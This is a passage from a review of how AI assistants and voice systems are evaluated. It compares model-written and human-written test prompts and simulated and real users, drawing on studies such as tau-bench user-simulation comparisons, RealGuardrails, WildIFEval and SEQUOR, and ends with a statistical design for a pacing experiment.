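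A test can also rank systems correctly while giving all of them scores that are too high. Synthetic prompts may therefore correctly show which of two voice systems is easier to control, yet exaggerate how well either would respond to a person.

### When the writer and the judge share habits

A language model that writes a test may favour its own answers, and the problem can become worse if it also scores them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured the two effects separately in machine translation. Each of three models wrote source texts, and all three translated them. The team then compared how each model ranked on its own test with how it ranked on the other two models' tests:

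self-bias = rank on its own test − average rank on the other models' tests

First place is rank 1, so a negative value means a model does better on its own test. A value of −0.5 is an advantage of half a place. The table shows averages for translation into English from four languages for which the models had relatively little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara.

| Model | Wrote the texts only | Wrote the texts and judged |
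|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

In the first column, independent software scored the translations, so each model's advantage came from the texts alone. When each model judged its own test, its advantage grew, and all three ranked themselves first.

The bias was much weaker when the models wrote English texts for translation. In the less familiar languages, each model used a narrow set of patterns that it could translate better than the other models could. The English texts were more varied and less distinctive. Xu and colleagues also tested open-ended chat and describe the bias in English and Korean as close to zero. That fits the results for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's bias towards itself was about as strong in English (−0.21) as in Bemba (−0.22).

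*Silencer* (2025) reports the same kind of advantage for models on mathematics and language tests that they wrote themselves. None of these experiments used persona or pacing prompts. The bias from writing a test matters only when the model that wrote it, or a closely related one, is among the systems tested. It cannot explain the Kyoto gain, because GPT-4.1 neither took the test nor scored it.

The judge can also favour a system trained on data from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) defines this bias as score inflation caused by that relationship. The risk is plausible wherever language models both write a system's training dialogues and score its replies, as they did for the role-playing speech model CharDuplex. Measuring it would require a second judge of similar ability that is unrelated to the model that wrote the dialogues.

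A similar risk is that a language model used as a judge favours systems from its own model family. F-Actor offers a partial check on this, because the system and its judge both come from the Llama family. The judge scored the reference dialogues 0.29 points lower than human raters did, and it scored two versions of F-Actor 0.32 and 0.35 points lower. If the judge had favoured F-Actor, the gap would have been smaller for F-Actor than for the reference dialogues.

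Using judges from several model families would reduce any preference for one family's style, but it cannot correct a mistake that they all make. In the web-search study, Ma and colleagues also had language models decide whether a searcher would need research to know a concept. Agreement between the models reached 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with people was only about 0.36. Of the concepts that people had marked as needing research, the models classified 16 to 32 per cent as common knowledge. A panel of such models could likewise agree that a synthetic prompt sounds like a user's, even if few users would write it.

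## What changes when real people replace simulated users

In many of the tests described so far, language models played both the user and the prompt writer. Several teams have now tested real people, and their results show how much a score can change when a person replaces a language model. These results are only indirect evidence about behavioural prompts, because the teams changed who talks to the system or what that person is trying to achieve, not who wrote the persona or pacing instructions.

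### The same tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated users on tau-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. The agent can look up and change records, and software counts a task as successful if the database ends up in the right state. Normally a language model plays the customer from a written description. The researchers gave the same 165 descriptions to 451 people in the United States and to 31 language models, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. Three separate groups of people worked through the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much one group differs from another.

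They summarise the results in the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores from 0 to 100:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + calibration + ratings) ÷ 6

The first four scores compare how people and simulators behave as customers. Calibration compares the agent's success rate with people to its success rate with simulators, on tasks of similar difficulty. The last score compares the survey ratings that people and models gave the same conversations.

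Each behavioural score averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If that share is M for a simulator and H for people, the score is:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives 100 × 30.6 ÷ 64.3, or about 48. The formula penalises both too much and too little of a behaviour. But it compares averages, so a simulator that behaves identically in every conversation could match a population of very different people.

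When the team compared the groups of people with one another, the groups scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and the worst scored 46.9. Newer models were not reliably more humanlike, as Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

The table shows some of the differences in behaviour for GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
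|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing the request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give more information at once. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person answered a request for identification with only a name and a postcode, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add bags to that booking, even though the agent had just said it did not match the trip. However, Zhou and colleagues counted changes of approach across all messages, not only those that followed a mistake, so the last row of the table does not directly measure reactions to errors.

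The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8 per cent with the most favourable. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". Both figures are based on software's scoring, though, which matches customers' opinions poorly. Of the conversations that the software marked as failures, people judged 70.6 per cent successful.

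An assistant's lower score with a simulator does not prove that the simulator is realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes models trained on real users' messages and treats the drop in assistants' scores as a sign of greater realism. In tau-bench, the agent also did worse with four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour than with people. But all four scored below the best general-purpose models on the index, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's failures to these models' trouble with complicated role instructions.

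On a three-step scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness more than one step higher than the surveyed people who had talked to the agent, but it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task had succeeded. In any persona test, an LLM judge that is reasonably accurate about task success may therefore still be far too generous about whether the persona sounds natural.

### Asking the simulator to act more human

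An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a new prompt that asked for varied tone, uncertainty, gradual disclosure, push-back and frustration after errors. The experiment is therefore also a small test of a behavioural prompt.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
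| Containing a polite word | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Showing emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changing the request or approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

Politeness moved about halfway to the human level, but uncertainty overshot it. Frustration fell slightly, although the prompt included an instruction to express it. The standard prompt already matched people on that measure, so realism did not require more frustration. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rate with simulated users became a worse predictor of its success rate with people. Fifty tasks are too few to show that no prompt could do better. Still, the result resembles the side effects of persona prompts in text chat, where asking for one quality disturbed others.

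### Errors in both directions

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) found that the effect of simulated users on difficulty varies between tasks, so developers can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. The study used 18 of tau-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To select them, the team had GPT-4o also play the customer, five times per task, and chose three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to all five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the same customers.

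The agent succeeded in 45.2 per cent of attempts with the American participants, compared with 50 per cent in simulation. The overall difference is small because larger errors partly cancel out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On moderately hard tasks, its success rate fell from 60 per cent in simulation to 39.0 per cent with people. The average error, ignoring its direction, was 15.1 percentage points.

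Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the team selected them. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so a second set of simulated runs would probably also have gone better. Selection is a less likely explanation for the moderately hard tasks. With the same simulator, the agent succeeded in 67.8 per cent of all the shop tasks, so repeat runs of the 60 per cent group should, if anything, have succeeded more often. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could shift the result considerably.

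The agent also succeeded less often for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4 per cent of attempts) than for speakers of Standard American English (50.6 per cent). The simulator matched the African American Vernacular English speakers less closely too, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 33.4 and 52.1 per cent, although the lower figure comes from only 22 people. The gap between dialects remained after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because the team recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, they could not separate the effect of wording from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

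Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator to see who was at fault. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2 per cent of the failures with people and 40.0 per cent of those with the simulator. Role-playing may account for part of this difference, because someone working from a paragraph of instructions can easily miss a condition they would remember if the order were their own. So simulated customers may be too competent, and paid participants may be more careless than real customers.

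Changing the simulator's prompt reduced the error for some groups and raised it for others. An instruction to use polite words sparingly reduced the average error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a typical name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. The team regrouped the tasks by difficulty after each change, again from a handful of runs, so some of these differences are likely to be noise.

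### Whether simulated users push back

Both tau-bench studies paid people to play a part. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) instead used the WildChat logs, in which people talked to chatbots for their own purposes. Huang looked for replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. The simulator then received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real one. The main sample has 1,777 conversations, and the main simulator was gpt-6-luna, a much newer model than most in the tau-bench studies.

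An LLM judge labelled a message as push-back if the user doubted or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position. Among users who replied, 20.5 per cent pushed back after a challenge and 8.2 per cent after an endorsement. The simulator pushed back in 27.1 per cent of cases after either. Huang subtracts one difference from the other:

stance gap = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 points

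If the simulator were too argumentative in general, both of its rates would be too high by the same amount, and the subtraction would remove the excess. The gap therefore measures how much less the simulator responds to being contradicted than real people do.

The simulator responded much more strongly to whether the assistant was right, as judged by another language model.

| Assistant's reply | Real users pushed back | Simulator pushed back |
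|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The oddest behaviour is in the last row. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator, which was supposed to be playing that user, objected to it on technical grounds.

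Huang suggests that the simulator behaves like an expert checking facts. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that machine-written search queries use specialist vocabulary. Asking a simulator to play someone less knowledgeable does not reliably limit the knowledge it uses, so Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, try to restrict that knowledge.

The evidence for the stance gap is weaker than the evidence for the effect of correctness. After a challenge, the simulator claimed in 21.2 per cent of its messages that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), and Huang did not count these as push-back. Counting half of them would shrink the gap to about 5 points, and counting all of them would eliminate it. One alternative judge also found almost no gap in a sample of 100 conversations. The simulator's sensitivity to correctness appeared under every definition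 of push-back that Huang tried.

As simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 distinguished challenges from endorsements at least as much as real users did, but they pushed back too often, after 50.0 and 43.4 per cent of challenges respectively, compared with about 21 per cent for real users in the same conversations. Showing gpt-6-luna examples of real replies brought its overall pushback rate closer to that of real users but did not make it more sensitive to disagreement.

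Instructing the simulator to use only what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, worked better on average. The difference between challenges and endorsements rose to 12 points, close to the 10 points for real users in the same conversations. But much of the simulator's underlying behaviour did not change. It still disputed 52.0 per cent of the challenges judged incorrect, down from 53.7 per cent.

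A developer might tell an AI tutor to correct mistakes gently but firmly. A student simulated by a model like gpt-6-luna would object mostly when the tutor was wrong. It would seldom defend a mistaken belief, which is the situation the instruction was written for. The tutor could therefore pass a test with simulated students and still give in when a real student insists on a wrong answer.

### Customers who could walk away

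Losing interest is also hard to simulate. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. As in Huang's study, a language model took over the customer's role and continued each conversation from the same point as the real customer. It imitated eventual buyers well. Among people who did not buy, 25.1 per cent of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. The simulated messages more often showed the customer still considering the purchase (40.1 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent of the real ones).

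Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. The average error fell to about a fifth, largely because the simulator now made the buyers too reluctant. The gap between its errors for buyers and non-buyers barely changed. A developer who checked only the average would have concluded that the instruction had worked.

Tests designed to check simulated users can also miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three existing sets of tests all failed to detect when a simulated user gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others, even though this changed the agents' ranking.

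All of these comparisons used typed text, so they provide little evidence about pacing. Simulated callers in voice tests are also limited. In tau-Voice, the simulator receives a transcript of the agent's words instead of the audio, so a hurried or soothing delivery might change when the caller speaks but cannot change what the caller says. A person asked to rate a "calm" voice would be reacting largely to qualities of the sound that this simulator never receives.

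### When people write the prompts

People take over the prompt writer's job in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025). The team showed each participant an image and asked them to reproduce it by writing prompts, with five attempts. The image came from the same model that the participant was using, which guaranteed that the model could produce it. This separates two reasons why a user might be disappointed:

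shortfall = (best possible result − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user got)

The first bracket measures the model's limits. The second measures steerability, or how well people can get the model to do what it can do. When the target comes from the model itself, the first bracket is zero, so the whole shortfall comes from steering. Similarly, a voice model may be able to speak in exactly the unhurried manner a user wants, but the user may never find the words that produce it.

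The main experiment covered ten image models, 277 participants and 554 target images. Separate raters said they would be dissatisfied with 60 per cent of the attempts. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in only 62 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Poor descriptions only partly explained these results, because in 54 per cent of cases raters thought a participant's first prompt described the target better than it described the image the model had produced from it.

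Vafa and colleagues then asked how much of the improvement came from learning. They gave GPT-4o a participant's first prompt and had it write four more detailed versions without seeing the target or any of the images. Software picked the image closest to the target from each set. The blind rewrites achieved 52 per cent of the improvement that people had made with the same number of attempts, and 20 rewrites achieved 87 per cent. So at least half of the improvement that looks like skill could come from having several tries. However, the rewrites were not random, because GPT-4o was told to add detail, which may help with most images. The software also used the target to choose the best result.

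Participants did better when they could choose instead of describe. In a second experiment with 500 people and an older image model, some participants wrote only the first prompt and then picked from variations that the system suggested. With the best version of this method, the final image was closer to the target than the first image in 74.2 per cent of cases, compared with 54.7 per cent for rewriting the prompt. The team had used a simulated user to train the system to make useful suggestions, and these also helped real people, so a simulation can be useful even when it does not copy people faithfully. The same approach might suit pacing, though the team did not test this, because it is probably easier to recognise a comfortable speaking rate than to describe one.

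The language-model experiment was much smaller, with 62 participants, 118 target headlines and five models. Each participant saw an ordinary news headline and a restyled version, and had to write instructions to turn the first into the second without using words that appeared only in the target. Raters were very satisfied with fewer than one result in five. They judged the last attempt closer to the target than the first in 47 per cent of cases, which is no better than chance.

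One participant aimed for a headline that promised a critical analysis of an actor's "artistic evolution". The first attempt included both "artistic evolution" and "a critical examination". The participant then asked for it to be more creative, less scientific and less fancy, and by the fifth attempt neither phrase remained.

This experiment is more relevant than the one on images, because style instructions for text are closer to persona prompts, but it is weaker evidence. Participants could not use the target's words, which made the task harder than ordinary use, where someone who wants a "critical analysis" can ask for one. They were also copying a style that somebody else had chosen, for a single headline. A person who wants a patient teacher has no exact target and might accept many different results.

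### Personal prompts and the people they describe

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the missing comparison. It recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had recorded their preferences about AI two years earlier, and had them judge the effect of a system prompt about themselves. Each participant talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. One was the standard model. Another had a system prompt that described the participant, using either facts such as age and gender or a profile that GPT-4o had written from their stated preferences and earlier conversations. The other two had been trained further on people's ratings.

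After one reply from each, participants preferred the standard model in 22.0 per cent of trials, the one with the personal prompt in 17.7 per cent, and the two trained models in 28.5 and 31.8 per cent. The personal prompt made the model slightly less popular with the people it described. Replies with the prompt were shorter than the standard model's, at 262 characters against 306, and most of the disadvantage disappeared once the team adjusted for length. The prompt described the user, which is somewhat different from instructing the model how to behave, and nobody tested a version that the participants had written as a prompt themselves.

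Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from their profile. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the same order as people did. But it picked the same favourite as the person it was imitating in only 32.3 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The participants' own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8 per cent of the time. A developer might therefore use simulated users to learn which of several tutors is most popular overall, but they would be a poor guide to whether a particular student would like a tutor adjusted for that student.

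## Tests built on instructions that people wrote

Some teams take their test instructions from leaked system prompts, online forums and chat logs, because recruiting real users does not show whether a system follows real instructions if a researcher or a language model writes the prompts. Such text is untidy, so the teams filter and edit it first. In doing so, they remove many requests about the system's manner, which are often hard to score.

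### System prompts from the GPT Store

Many companies keep their system prompts private, but users have extracted some and posted them in public collections. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) merges four of these collections into 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Most of the text specifies how a product should operate, and much less concerns values or refusals. Some prompts are reconstructions, so their exact wording is uncertain.

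Prompts by people who build their own assistants are closer to what users would write. To build a test called RealGuardrails, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, collected such prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish custom versions of ChatGPT, and from HuggingChat, a free chatbot site. Studies of real prompts can share sources. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of 88 prompts from AI products, draws on six public collections, two of which also supplied prompts for RealGuardrails.

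Mu and colleagues first removed prompts that depended on uploaded files or outside services, then very long, partly duplicated, non-English and obscene ones. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to list the guardrails in each remaining prompt, defining a guardrail as an instruction that a reply either clearly follows or clearly breaks. "Respond only in English" would qualify, but a general instruction to be humorous would not. They discarded prompts without guardrails, including simple role-play prompts, so they would probably have removed a prompt that only said "You are a patient teacher".

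The researchers kept 14 of the roughly 1,860 remaining prompts for testing and used the rest for training. They edited the 14 for clarity and added rules to each requiring the model to stay on task, so the system prompts in the test are partly their own work.

Mu and colleagues wrote 239 test cases by hand. The user's message fits the system prompt in some cases and conflicts with it in others. In about half, the system prompt also contains a list of banned words. Another 504 cases fill the conversation with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to distract the model. GPT-4o passed 65.3 per cent of the handwritten cases and 54.6 per cent of the distracting ones, while o3-mini passed 83.3 and 81.5 per cent.

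Both models are now old, and developers have worked on this problem since. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent on 16 tests of how models handle conflicting instructions.

These scores mostly measure whether a model obeys firm rules under pressure. One system prompt in RealGuardrails, for an assistant that writes sales emails, specifies a tone that is "always neutral and never too excited". In the published test case, a user asks the assistant to email Apple's chief executive for help cancelling a subscription. The case tests whether the model declines this unrelated request, not whether its tone is neutral.

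The real prompts in RealGuardrails contained 5.1 guardrails on average. In a separate experiment, Mu and colleagues added up to 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that" to the prompt of an adventure game. All five models' pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. A persona that works well alone in a system prompt might therefore work less well among a product's other rules.

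### Custom instructions from Reddit

Users most often write standing instructions about a chatbot's behaviour on its settings page. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) started with 115 custom instructions and prompts that people had shared on Reddit. Because the study was about how people look for information, the team removed role-play requests, such as one to speak like Donald Trump, and attempts to get round safety rules, which left 65.

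GPT-5 Mini, acting as an auditor, held conversations with GPT-5 Chat under each instruction and flagged replies that seemed to break that instruction. It flagged at least one conversation for 84.6 per cent of the instructions, but two human experts both confirmed a violation in only 22.2 per cent of the flagged conversations, and at least one did in 48.1 per cent.

The experts' disagreement partly reflects how people write instructions. One user wanted short answers to questions in brackets and full answers to all others, and GPT-5 Chat did this inconsistently. Another had asked for concise replies, and the model wrote three paragraphs when the auditor requested three. Whether that was a failure depends on which request the user would have prioritized, and the study included no way to ask them. People who share their instructions on Reddit are probably more experienced than most users.

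### From chat logs to WildIFEval

Chat logs offer far more material. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between people and chatbots on public test sites from April to August 2023. To build *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) took the first user message from each conversation and removed non-English, toxic and programming requests. They then used a language model to judge whether each message set a task with constraints, and kept the 10 per cent with the most confident yes answers. GPT-4o split each of these messages into separate constraints. The test has 7,523 tasks with 24,731 different constraints.

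This filter is likely to remove some behavioural prompts, because the filtering model is instructed to reject any task that requires the assistant to ask follow-up questions. One of the examples to reject is a message that gives the assistant the persona of a fantasy writer helping with a game of Dungeons & Dragons and tells it always to ask questions before it answers. The filter could also reject a request for a tutor who asks what the student already knows.

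Other requests about manner remain, and two of the eight types of constraint are "Persona and Role" and "Style and Tone". They range from "Keep the tone informal" to a character who must excel at ninjutsu. Lior and colleagues tested 14 models and had one of them, DeepSeek-V3, judge every constraint. The best models met all the constraints in about 70 per cent of tasks. With about 3.25 constraints per task, that is roughly what one would expect if a model met each constraint independently 90 per cent of the time:

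0.9³·²⁵ ≈ 0.71

The team found that the success rate for individual constraints hardly changed when a task had more of them. But a longer list gives a model more chances to miss one, so the score for meeting every constraint falls.

In WildIFEval, models' ranking on persona constraints agreed closely with their ranking on style and tone, but only weakly with their rankings on most other types of constraint. A model's general instruction-following score is therefore an imperfect guide to how well it will take on a role. WildIFEval's scores also don't measure how much an instruction changes a model's behavior, because they include constraints that the model would have met without any instruction.

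### Fifty turns with a real constraint

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) address the baseline problem directly. They used the same chat logs, but had a language model extract constraints from every user message in a conversation. After removing duplicates, non-English text and offensive words, they applied three more filters, each using three LLM judges and 100 different tasks per constraint.

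1. The constraint must make sense for at least 70 per cent of the tasks, which excludes "include a Python function".
2. At least 70 per cent of replies written without the constraint must break it, which excludes "answer in proper English".
3. The judges must all agree on whether a reply meets the constraint in at least 70 per cent of cases, which excludes "write a creative response".

These filters left 1,446 constraints. The second filter removes constraints that models often satisfy by default, so a high score is good evidence that the instruction had an effect. But it also tends to remove requests close to a chatbot's usual manner. "Be patient and friendly" could fail the second filter because most replies already seem friendly, or the third because judges disagree about patience.

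SEQUOR's final set kept requests about manner when they were distinctive, such as "All responses must be snarky", "Respond like a psychiatrist" and "Pace: Fast-paced, Engaging". The last concerns the pace of the writing, since SEQUOR uses only text.

SEQUOR's constraints come from people, but much of the rest of the test is synthetic. A language model wrote the user's questions from descriptions of 200 imaginary people, and templates introduce the constraints with phrases such as "In every reply, abide by this rule". The extraction step can change what a request means. In an example in the extraction prompt, a user wants a formal email to their boss, and the extracted constraint is "Write in formal tone". SEQUOR applies such a constraint to up to 50 replies on different subjects, although the person may have wanted only one formal email.

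Canaverde and colleagues tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the share of replies that met all current constraints fell between the first turn and the last.

| Constraints in the conversation | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One from the start | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Three from the start | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| One, replaced every 10 turns | 22.7 | 11.5 |
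| One, with others added at turns 11 and 21 | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| Random additions and replacements | 27.2 | 9.0 |

The largest drop is partly due to the model having to meet one constraint at the first turn and three at the last. But from turn 21 onwards, models did worse when the three constraints had arrived one at a time than when all three were given at the start. A user who corrects a tutor's manner little by little may therefore get worse results than one who states everything at once.

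When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level and then fell again. At turn 50, the current constraint was only nine turns old, yet the average drop was nearly as large as for a constraint that had applied throughout the conversation. Canaverde and colleagues also found that accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than at the start. This resembles persona drift, except that the age of the instruction is clearly not the only cause.

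Truncation may account for some of the decline. When a conversation became too long for a model's input, the software kept only the most recent part, so an instruction from the first turn could have been lost. GPT-oss-120B was the most exposed to this, with conversations that averaged 95,000 tokens when there was one constraint. The judge also missed about 12 per cent of compliant replies in a check with known answers, so the scores are probably somewhat too low throughout, but that alone would not explain a fall from one turn to the next.

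### Common requests and rare ones

A test based only on real requests can miss a weakness with rare ones, because chat logs contain mostly common requests. Chang and colleagues sampled their goals evenly for this reason.

Suppose that 95 per cent of users who adjust a voice tutor want it to speak more slowly and wait longer before replying. The other 5 per cent want it to speak more slowly but reply sooner. The tutor satisfies 90 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. The overall score depends on how much weight each request gets:

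weighted by use: 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5 per cent

weighted equally: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 per cent

The first figure is an estimate of how often users get what they ask for. The second shows how well the tutor handles the range of possible requests, and it reveals the problem with the rare request. Both are correct, but a developer who reports only one could mislead readers who wanted the other.

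Coverage and realism are also separate choices, since coverage depends on which behaviours a test requests and realism depends partly on how it words the requests. Chang and colleagues covered many combinations of goals but worded them all with one template. They checked that people in real chats do make requests about the chosen qualities, such as formality and length, which supports the choice of qualities but not the wording.

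A researcher could choose an even spread of goals and ask people to express each one. This works best for common goals, because someone who asks for a rare combination only at a researcher's request is pretending to want it. Lior and colleagues compromise in the other direction by using real requests, while acknowledging that tests built from chosen constraints allow more controlled analysis and that real requests can be too noisy to show clear patterns.

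### Letting people try different ways of handling interruptions

None of these tests involves speech. *PersonaKit (PK)* (Jeon and Choi, 2026) describes a free web platform on which people can talk to a voice system with different personas and interruption policies. Jeon and Choi, at Emory University, built it because many voice systems stop whenever the user speaks, which suits an assistant persona better than a drill sergeant persona.

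When a user interrupts, the browser stops the audio and records which words the system had not yet spoken. A language model then classifies the interruption as an attempt to take over, a helpful addition, a change of topic or a backchannel. The software chooses among four responses, with probabilities that the researcher sets for each persona. For a dominant character who faces an attempt to take over, they might be:

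| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resume the unfinished sentence | 50% |
| Override the user | 25% |
| Bridge between the two | 15% |
| Yield to the user | 10% |

The software adds the chosen response to the system prompt as an instruction, and the language model writes the next line accordingly. The platform uses a numerical setting to control how often the character does something and a written instruction to control how the character does it.

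In a pilot study, five people each talked to eight personas under three conditions, for a total of 120 sessions. The system always yielded in the first condition and used the probabilities in the second. In the third, the language model chose its own response from the persona description alone, which tests how a written persona influences turn-taking. After each persona, participants rated the three versions from −1 to 1 and picked a favourite.

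For the drill sergeant and the grumpy tavern keeper, average naturalness was 0.20 when the system always yielded, 0.60 when it used the probabilities and 0.30 when the model chose. Even so, the version in which the model chose got 60 per cent of the votes. For the AI assistant and the librarian, the version that always yielded got 70 per cent.

Each of these percentages comes from ten votes by five people. If all three versions were equally popular and every vote were independent, the chance that one version would get at least seven of the ten votes for a given pair of personas would be about 6 per cent. Across the study's four pairs, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 22 per cent. The rise in naturalness from 0.20 to 0.60 is also weak evidence, because just two ratings changing from −1 to 1 would produce it.

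Jeon and Choi call the pilot "descriptive, not inferential". It shows that the platform can run live comparisons and gives researchers a reason to test whether people prefer different turn-taking from different characters, but it can't establish that they do. Nobody checked the classification of interruptions against human labels. The system also took one to two seconds to respond to an interruption, which may have affected how natural every version felt.

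The platform records each interruption and the response to it, so a larger study could also calculate realised rates. If participants wrote the persona descriptions themselves, researchers could test whether the model still did not yield when playing a drill sergeant.

### A direct test of who writes the prompt

No published study appears to have compared people's pacing instructions with a language model's on the same voice system. The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could let people talk to the system, then ask those who want faster or slower replies to type what they would tell it. A language model would write its own instructions from a description of the same situation.

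The researchers would then play the same recordings of users to the system under all four kinds of instruction and measure the delay before each reply. The table shows invented average delays, in milliseconds, to illustrate what they might find. The prompt effect is the delay with a slow instruction minus the delay with a fast one.

| Who wrote the instruction | Fast | Slow | Prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
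| Language model | 500 | 1,100 | 600 |
| People | 600 | 1,050 | 450 |

Both kinds of instruction work in this example, so a separate test of each would find control. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two prompt effects:

D = (1,100 − 500) − (1,050 − 600) = 150 ms

A positive D means that machine-written prompts make the system look more controllable than it is for people, but only if both groups asked for the same thing. People might write "a bit slower, please" where a model writes "pause for a long time before every answer", and a smaller effect would then be the correct response to the milder request. To check this, independent readers could rate how large a change each instruction asks for, without knowing who wrote it.

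The number of replies required depends on how much delays vary. If each of the four cells has n independent replies with a standard deviation of σ, the average for each cell has a variance of σ²/n. D combines four such averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n. To detect a true difference of δ, the researchers need:

n = 4σ²(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ δ²

Here z₁ is 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a standard deviation of 400 ms and a difference of 100 ms:

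n = 4 × 400² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 100² ≈ 502

That is 502 replies per cell, or about 2,000 in total. Detecting a single prompt effect of 100 ms would take only 251 replies in each of two cells, a quarter as many overall. A study can therefore be large enough to show that prompts work but much too small to show that one kind works better than another.

Using the same recordings in every cell reduces the number needed, because some questions take longer to answer whatever the instruction. If delays for the same recording had a correlation of 0.5 between cells, comparing them recording by recording would halve that number.

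### Why many replies to a few prompts are not enough

A voice system can produce 502 replies to a single instruction in an afternoon, but those replies would mostly show how it responds to that instruction. If the system ignores one person's phrase "no rush", it will probably do so in most of the recordings. More replies make the estimate for that phrase more precise, but they don't show how the system responds to other people's wording.

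A standard correction uses ρ, the share of the variation in delays within a cell that comes from differences between authors. If each author's instruction produces m replies, then:

effective number of replies = actual number ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose ten people each write one slow instruction and the researchers collect 50 replies to each. With ρ = 0.1, the 500 replies are equivalent to 500 ÷ 5.9, or about 85, independent ones. Even with unlimited replies, ten instructions could never provide the equivalent of more than 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 independent replies. The table shows what it would take to reach the equivalent of 502 independent replies in each cell.

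| Replies per author | Authors per cell | Replies per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 502 | 502 |
| 5 | 141 | 705 |
| 10 | 96 | 960 |
| 50 | 60 | 3,000 |

The value of 0.1 is only an example, and a pilot study would have to estimate the real one. If each person wrote both a fast and a slow instruction, the researchers could calculate one prompt effect per person, which would remove some of the differences between people. The number of people would still matter most, because the system may respond strongly to one person's pair of instructions and hardly at all to another's.

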